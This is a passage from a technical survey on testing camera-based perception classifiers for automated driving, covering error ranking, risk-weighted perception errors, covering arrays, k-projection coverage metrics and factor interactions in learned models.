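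Popov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 model, built an eight-state model that adds the duration of errors. They vary one or more parameters at a time to find which affect the accident rate. A parameter with little effect needs only a rough estimate, so less data has to be collected.

However, such a result can depend on the other parameters. In one set of calculations, the planner made mistakes only after perception had overlooked a hazard. Raising the probability of overlooking a hazard from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ raised the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours about tenfold, to 10⁻³. In another set, the planner also made mistakes when it had correct information, and these caused most accidents. Raising the probability of overlooking a hazard from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ therefore had almost no effect on the probability of a serious accident. A team that dismissed perception errors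 because of the second result would have to reconsider them as soon as it improved the planner.

### Ranking the confusions a network is prone to

With many classes, most confusions never occur in a test, so there is no measured rate to compare with a cut-off. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), rank confusions using only the training images. Their network distinguishes 43 German traffic signs, which makes 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. For each class, they collect the scores that the network gives its training images and fit a normal distribution to them. They then measure the distance d between the distributions of each pair of classes and define the network's vulnerability to confusing them as

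v = 1 − d / (largest distance between any two classes).

The highest quarter of the values counts as high vulnerability, the lowest quarter as low, and the rest as moderate. In a test on 10,000 images, the network made 388 errors, of which 284 were confusions ranked high, 103 moderate and one low.

Discarding the low-ranked quarter would therefore have removed about 450 confusions but missed one error in 388. The ranking measures similarity rather than severity, and it gives both directions of a confusion the same value, so a team still has to rate the harm separately before it discards anything.

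### Weighting errors by their consequences

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate the risk of each perception error in each state. They treat the errors as random moves in a model of the whole system and work out the distribution of future costs after each one. An analyst can measure risk by the average of that distribution or, more cautiously, by the average of its worst part. The weight of a state is the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error.

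They apply this to a camera system that detects other aircraft. The highest weights belong to states with just enough time to avoid a collision. When the other aircraft is very close, the weight is low because the collision will happen whether or not the system detects that aircraft.

This qualifies the rule that a missed object is worst when near. The vehicle in the earlier table hits a pedestrian 5 m away at full speed even if the classifier is right. At 19 m, it avoids the collision if the classifier is right and hits the pedestrian at full speed if the classifier misses them. At 130 km/h, the corresponding distance is about 100 m, which counts as "far". The near case gives the correct severity, but a team that also tested the classifier only at that distance would learn nothing about the detections that could save someone.

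Corso and colleagues used the weights to choose training images and to penalise risky errors during training. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. Compared with ordinary training, choosing images by weight reduced near collisions by 33%, and using both techniques reduced them by 37%. They note that the method gives no safety guarantee.

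Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, assess errors while the vehicle is driving. Their program compares the scene as perceived with a plausible corrected scene and predicts how other road users may move in each. If A is the danger in the perceived scene, B the danger in the corrected scene and θ a threshold, the risk of the error is

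P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ).

Of 100 driving scenarios designed with perception failures, such as missed vehicles and wrong speeds, only 24 led to a collision. The program recognised 22 of these and raised five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative.

A team that used this program to discard errors would drop 73 of the 100 scenarios, including two that ended in a collision. The result on a real road could be worse, because the program was given an almost correct version of each scene. A real vehicle would first have to detect the error and reconstruct what it had missed. The share of harmless failures also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose.

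Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, need no planner. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each image and keep the highest value. If the object is stationary at distance R, the vehicle's speed is v and the reaction time is t, the required braking is

v² / (2(R − v × t)).

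Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop before an object 40 m away and at 6.1 m/s² for one 20 m away.

For a phantom, the measure is the average required braking multiplied by the duration of the error, which gives the total loss of speed. In one recording, a phantom vehicle persisted for 19 seconds. The required braking was gentle, at most 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed was 26 km/h, which a measure based only on peak braking would not reflect.

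On two datasets of street scenes, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. They recommend the measures for finding errors worth examining, but say the measures do not replace tests of the complete driving system. The phantom measure, for example, does not include the vehicle behind. Even slight braking could be dangerous if that vehicle is very close, so a low value is not enough reason to discard a phantom.

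### When the test no longer represents the road

Cuts based on rarity assume that the classifier makes the same errors on the road as in the test. Critics can object that weather, a new camera or a deliberate attack may turn a rare confusion into a common one. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their test with four kinds of altered images:

| Test images | Errors | Ranked high | Ranked moderate | Ranked low |
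|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 388 | 284 | 103 | 1 |
| Changed contrast | 415 | 299 | 112 | 4 |
| Blurred | 565 | 425 | 138 | 2 |
| Changed brightness | 704 | 533 | 156 | 15 |
| Random noise | 788 | 564 | 197 | 27 |

The ranking holds up fairly well, since the high-ranked confusions account for 72% to 76% of the errors in every row. But with random noise, the number of low-ranked errors rises from 1 to 27, while the total only doubles. A team that had discarded the low-ranked confusions based on the original images would have underestimated their rate by a factor of 27. This factor is imprecise because it is based on a single original error, but the team still needs a large safety margin. If it expects rates to rise up to 30-fold, it has to multiply the discarded rates by 30 before comparing their sum with ε.

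A second check can also catch errors discarded from the analysis. Agarwal and colleagues added networks that separately recognise a sign's shape, colours and exact meaning within its type. If they disagreed with the main network, the system reported no decision. This caught every low-ranked error in all five tests, but with random noise it caught only 69% of the high-ranked ones. Low-ranked errors are mostly confusions between signs that look different, so another network is unlikely to make the same mistake. However, the system also reported no decision for 5.6% of the original images, and the vehicle needs a safe response each time.

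Neither a margin nor a ranking is enough to protect against an attacker, who can choose a discarded case because nobody has prepared for it. Brief errors that a team might discard as too mild can also cause collisions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated attacks on a laser scanner. When the vehicle in front disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In the stationary-vehicle example by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, braking could fail for almost two seconds without a collision. Teams therefore have to use the actual controller and traffic situation to determine how long an error can last before it becomes dangerous.

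For attacks, a team can assume that the classifier makes the error every time, then examine the consequences and how easily someone could cause the error. The team can still discard impossible or dominated cases, because those judgments do not depend on the classifier's error rate. However, the attacker must not be able to disable anything the judgments rely on, such as the speed limiter. In the six-class example, discarding these cases leaves 144 or fewer. Examining them all would take only three days, so the team has little reason to discard any for being rare.

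## Covering combinations of a few factors at a time

A covering array is a shortened list of situations in which every combination of values of any k factors occurs at least once. Combinations of more than k factors may be missing. Software testers use covering arrays when they cannot test everything and expect few failures to depend on more than k factors at once. When a team discards a dominated case, it knows that a remaining case is at least as bad, but a covering array provides no such assurance about the cases left out.

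### Nine situations that contain every pair

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors in the six-class example, and each choice has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 pairs. Nine of the 81 situations are enough to include them all:

| No. | Speed | Distance | Road type | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | near | residential street | clear |
| 2 | low | middle | main road | poor |
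| 3 | low | far | motorway | reduced |
| 4 | medium | near | main road | reduced |
| 5 | medium | middle | motorway | clear |
| 6 | medium | far | residential street | poor |
| 7 | high | near | motorway | poor |
| 8 | high | middle | residential street | reduced |
| 9 | high | far | main road | clear |

In any two columns, each combination of values appears exactly once. A smaller array could not cover every pair, because speed and distance alone have nine combinations. With the 16 groups of errors, the array gives 16 × 9 = 144 cases instead of 1,296. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 27 situations, or 432 cases.

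An analyst can go further and treat the error as a fifth factor with 16 values. Each error then has to be paired with each value of the other factors only once, which takes three situations per error and as few as 48 cases in total. But each error may then appear in only one high-speed situation and one near situation, and these may be different situations. The team might therefore never consider what happens when the classifier reports a nearby pedestrian as debris at high speed.

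Removing an impossible combination from the array can leave other pairs uncovered. If a speed limiter rules out high speed on residential streets, the team has to delete situation 8, which is also the only situation that covers five other pairs, such as high speed in reduced visibility. Two new situations restore those pairs: high speed at middle distance on a main road in reduced visibility, and low speed at middle distance on a residential street in reduced visibility. The array then has ten situations, which makes 160 cases.

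### What the other 72 situations can hide

Keeping only the worst combination of speed and distance also left 144 cases, but those cases account for all 81 situations. The 144 cases from the array include only nine of the 81 situations for each error, so they may miss the worst one.

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h first detects a pedestrian 25 m ahead. On a dry road it stops within 19 m, as in the earlier examples. In rain, if the tyres allow only half as much braking, it needs 31 m and hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. The collision requires the rain, the speed and the short detection distance together. In the same rain, the vehicle would stop within 13 m from 30 km/h, and it would stop in time from 50 km/h if it detected the pedestrian 40 m ahead.

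Only situation 5 in the array combines medium speed with middle distance, and its visibility is clear. Reduced visibility, which includes rain, occurs in situations 3, 4 and 8, each with a different combination of speed and distance. An analyst who worked through all nine situations would find no collision in number 5 and could wrongly conclude that medium speed at middle distance is safe. An array for triples would include that speed and distance with rain.

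### Measuring how much a data set covers

Teams often have a set of images already and want to know which combinations it lacks. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a measure called quantitative k-projection coverage. It needs three things from experts:

- Categories, such as weather or road type, each of which assigns an image one of the values 0, 1, …, α.
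- A weight for each value, a whole number from 0 to β. The weights of the values in a combination are normally multiplied, and the product is the number of images that the combination requires.
- Constraints, which are logical rules that exclude impossible combinations.

A cell is one combination of values of k categories. The coverage is

sum of min(images in the cell, images required) / sum of images required,

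where both sums run over all possible cells for every choice of k categories. The minimum stops a surplus in one cell from making up for a shortage in another. If "near" and "poor visibility" each have a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1, the pair "near, poor" requires nine images and "near, clear" requires three.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with six data points and three categories, each with the values 0, 1 and 2. Three points have the values (2, 0, 2), two have (1, 1, 1) and one has (0, 2, 0). Every weight is 2. For k = 1, each category has three points with one value, of which only two count, plus two points with another value and one with the third. That makes 5 out of a required 6, or 15 out of 18 for all three categories. The last row of the table applies the same formula to k = 3:

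| k | Cells | Required per cell | Required in total | Counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 2 | 27 | 4 | 108 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 216 | 6 | 3% |

The same six points can look almost sufficient or almost useless, depending on k, the number of factors considered together. A coverage figure means little unless the team also reports k and the weights.

With n categories, the total requirement is at most

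C(n, k) × (α + 1)^k × β^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k categories from n. For a fixed k, this limit is a polynomial in n, α and β. The number of complete combinations, (α + 1)^n, grows exponentially with n.

Twenty categories with three values each have 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 complete combinations. With all weights equal to 1, covering the pairs involves only 190 × 9 = 1,710 requirements. For triples, Cheng and colleagues print 10,260, but their formula gives 1,140 × 27 = 30,780. They also state that α = 3, which by their definition would mean four values per category, although the other figures are for three.

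### Requirements and tests

There are far more requirements than tests, because one test meets many requirements. An image with values for 20 categories contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so it meets a ninth of the pair requirements.

Later tests overlap with earlier ones, but not so much that progress stops. A random combination of values meets any given pair requirement with a probability of 1/9. Some test must therefore meet at least a ninth of the requirements that are still open. A team that always picks such a test leaves at most 8/9 of them open each time, and

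1,710 × (8/9)^64 < 1,

so 64 tests are always enough for the pairs. The same argument gives 274 tests for the 30,780 triples. These are upper limits, and a good search may find smaller sets.

Constraints make the calculations harder. Counting the complete combinations that a set of constraints allows is #P-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. K-projection coverage only requires checking whether each cell is possible. Cheng and colleagues prove that this puts the problem in NP, meaning that a computer can verify a proposed solution quickly. Without constraints, a program can calculate k-projection coverage in polynomial time.

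Finding the fewest additional tests is easy for k = 1, because each new test can supply a missing value for every category at once. At most (α + 1) × β new tests are needed. For k = 3, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a single new test can raise the coverage to a given level. The proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of three-part logical conditions can all be true together. Each condition becomes an existing data point containing the one combination of values that violates it. A new test that adds a new combination to every triple of categories then exists only if all the conditions can be true together.

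### Searching for the next image

Cheng and colleagues use 0–1 integer programming, in which a solver chooses between 0 and 1 for each variable, to find the most useful next test. One variable stands for each value of each category, and exactly one value per category must be 1. Another variable stands for each cell that still lacks images. For a pair of values with variables a and b, and a cell with variable c, the program includes the constraint

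0 ≤ a + b − 2c ≤ 1.

The variable c must be 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the sum of the cell variables, which is the number of incomplete cells that the new test would add to. The program then updates its records and searches again. Choosing the best test at each step does not guarantee the smallest set of tests overall.

Their prototype applies this to a camera-based detector of vehicles ahead. It has six categories: weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), lane shape (straight, curvy), number of lanes (1 or 2), current lane (1 or 2), whether there is a vehicle in front, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. These make 96 combinations, but a vehicle cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72. That constraint also removes one of the 70 pairs of values.

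The search started with five existing images. Each time the solver proposed a combination, a driving simulator produced the matching scene, and a neural network could make the picture look more realistic. After six new images, the set of 11 covered all 69 possible pairs. The experiment shows that a program can find and produce the missing combinations. Cheng and colleagues report the growth in coverage but not the detector's performance, so it is unclear whether the new images revealed any errors.

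### Factors missing from the list

With all weights equal to 1, k-projection coverage is simply the share of valid combinations that occur in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) calls this t-way combinatorial coverage, with t in place of k. It also uses a measure for comparing two data sets, set difference combinatorial coverage:

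combinations in the test data but not in the training data / combinations in the test data.

The value is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data and 1 if they contain none. Suppose a team trains a classifier on all 27 situations with clear visibility and tests it with the nine-row array. The training data contain 36 of the array's 54 pairs and lack the other 18, so the value is 18/54, or 0.33. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a model that trains on one data set and then has to work on another.

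Both measures depend on the list of factors. Sahu and Carlan measured pair coverage for a network that identifies railway tracks in images. The test set contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The labels for weather included sunny, rainy and cloudy but not fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's mean intersection over union fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. This score measures how well the areas that the network marks overlap with the correct ones. In their other case study, a network failed to recognise 3.3% of stop signs in the original images and 32.6% with artificial snow, another condition missing from the labels.

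A higher k would not have revealed either gap. Even a test set that covers every combination of all the listed factors may still include no fog if fog is not one of those factors.

### How many factors cause a software failure

The case for testing small combinations comes mainly from conventional software. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, a typical two-factor fault appears only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. Testing either condition alone would not reveal the fault, but any set of tests that covers all pairs would.

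Research on how many factors combine to cause a failure grew out of a 2001 paper on medical-device software. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, one to four interacting variables triggered the failures in that study, and nobody had looked at this distribution before, although testing pairs had been popular for years. In medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of the faults and at most two factors caused 96%, according to a tutorial from SBA Research (2019). Faults in server software were more complex. NIST found no failure that involved more than six factors in thousands of reports from different kinds of software.

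Testing only pairs of factors was often not enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that testing pairs could find between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the investigation. NIST (2016) therefore recommends arrays that cover combinations of three to six factors. The example has only four factors, so an array that covers combinations of four includes all 81 situations.

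NIST also draws the stronger conclusion that, if all failures involve at most t factors, testing every combination of t factors is "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing". The evidence for that condition comes from reports of past failures, which include only failures that somebody encountered. A fault that needs seven conditions, each true in one use out of ten, would appear once in ten million uses, so a product with a few hundred users might never reveal it. Presentation slides from NASA (2012) list the number of users for each kind of software, from tens to hundreds of millions, and raise the question of whether the remaining faults involve more factors once users have found the simple ones. The slides also call for more empirical work.

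### Interactions in learned models

In a conventional program, a fault in a line that checks two conditions involves those two conditions. A neural network has no such lines, and its output can depend on thousands of pixels together. Nothing in its construction limits how many factors interact, so evidence from conventional software cannot establish how large k must be for a classifier.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) provide more direct evidence in *TestifAI*. They tested five learned models, including one that detects objects in street scenes and one that recognises German traffic signs. They altered the inputs by, for example, blurring or darkening images, and gave each alteration six levels of severity, counting no change as one level. Three alterations give 216 combinations of levels, and four give 1,296. They measured the model's accuracy on at least 1,000 inputs for every combination,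 so they could compare predictions with the full results.

Arif and colleagues train a second model, a random forest of 100 decision trees, on the tested model's results for at most two alterations at a time. With three alterations, these results cover 91 of the 216 combinations: one with no alteration, 15 with one and 75 with two. The random forest then predicts the results for the other 125. This method does not assume that alterations act independently. If they did, testing each one alone would be enough. A model correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate alterations would be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three.

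The reported error for groups of combinations is below 7%, which suggests that pairs of alterations determine most of the effect of three or four together. But the error reached almost 11 percentage points for one group, in which all three alterations were fairly severe and the random forest had seen none of the combinations. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, so up to 21 of the other 125 could have been off by more than 10 points.

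An error of 10 percentage points may be acceptable for comparing two models, but it is far too large for a safety requirement that allows one missed pedestrian in a thousand. An average over many combinations can also hide one in which the model fails badly. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method may misjudge models in which three or more alterations interact strongly, and suggest also testing some combinations of three.

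Interactions also differ between models. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) examines two models that control robots from camera images and instructions. For OpenVLA, when both the lighting and the camera view were disturbed, correcting the lighting alone reduced the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the view alone reduced it by 0.19, and correcting both reduced it by 0.86. The other model, π0.5, was sensitive mainly to blur, and the effects were mostly additive.

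For OpenVLA, either disturbance alone can cause failure, so testing one factor at a time would find both problems. A team that started from the combined failure and corrected only one factor would see little improvement and might dismiss that factor as harmless. Because the two models behaved differently, a value of k that was large enough for one classifier may be too small for its successor.

Some classification errors occur only when several factors change together, so a search that varies one factor at a time would miss them. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that can find such errors. Experts list factors and their values, a covering array selects the combinations, and a program turns each combination into a text description and generates a set of images from it. Classifiers that usually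 recognised minivans mistook them for snowploughs, pickups or police vans much more often in particular combinations.

Researchers also apply combinatorial testing beyond road conditions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which covers combinations of active neurons, and CIT4DNN, which covers combinations of features in a compressed representation of the images. A third method, LV-CIT, tests classifiers that assign several labels to one image and covers combinations of those labels. For scenes that contain several objects, a team could use it to make sure that every pair of classes appears together in some image, without testing every possible group of objects.

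### Why one image per combination is not enough

If a conventional program fails whenever the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2, one test with those values reveals the fault. But a classifier may recognise one pedestrian in the rain and miss the next, who wears a darker coat. If it misses 30% of pedestrians in a certain situation, a single image has a 70% chance of showing no error, and if it misses 1%, that chance rises to 99%.

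The training data raise the same problem. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Virginia Tech and NIST, point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so a combination that occurs only once may have no influence on its behaviour, yet simple coverage still counts it as covered. They therefore measure how often each combination occurs and how an uneven distribution affects the model.

The pilot study used one public data set and several classical learning algorithms. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more uneven. Measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always correct it. A team therefore cannot assume that filling the emptiest cells will improve a classifier, and has to retrain and test it again. The study was small and did not include deep networks, so its results may not carry over to a camera classifier.

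Metzen and colleagues generate many images per combination instead of relying on a single image. In one illustration, they use 400. If a classifier made no errors on 400 images, a team could say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such images was below about 0.75%. A sample of that size is enough to find combinations in which a classifier often fails, but not to confirm an error rate below 0.1%. The generated images may also show the wrong class or conditions, so Metzen and colleagues rank the combinations by the median score of the correct class, which a few faulty images hardly change.

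The weights in k-projection coverage can also be set to require more than one image of each combination. If every value has a weight of 55, each pair requires 55 × 55 = 3,025 images, roughly the number needed to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. For one class, the nine-row array meets this requirement with 9 × 3,025 = 27,225 images. Testing all 81 situations with 3,025 images each would take 245,025 images.

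The smaller test gives error rates for nine situations. To estimate the other 72, the team has to assume how the factors combine. The simplest model has a base rate and two adjustments for each of the four factors, nine numbers in all. The nine measured rates are just enough to calculate these numbers, so the model would fit the measurements perfectly even if the factors interacted strongly. To check the model, the team has to test more situations, such as medium speed at middle distance on a main road in the rain, and compare the measured rates with the predictions.
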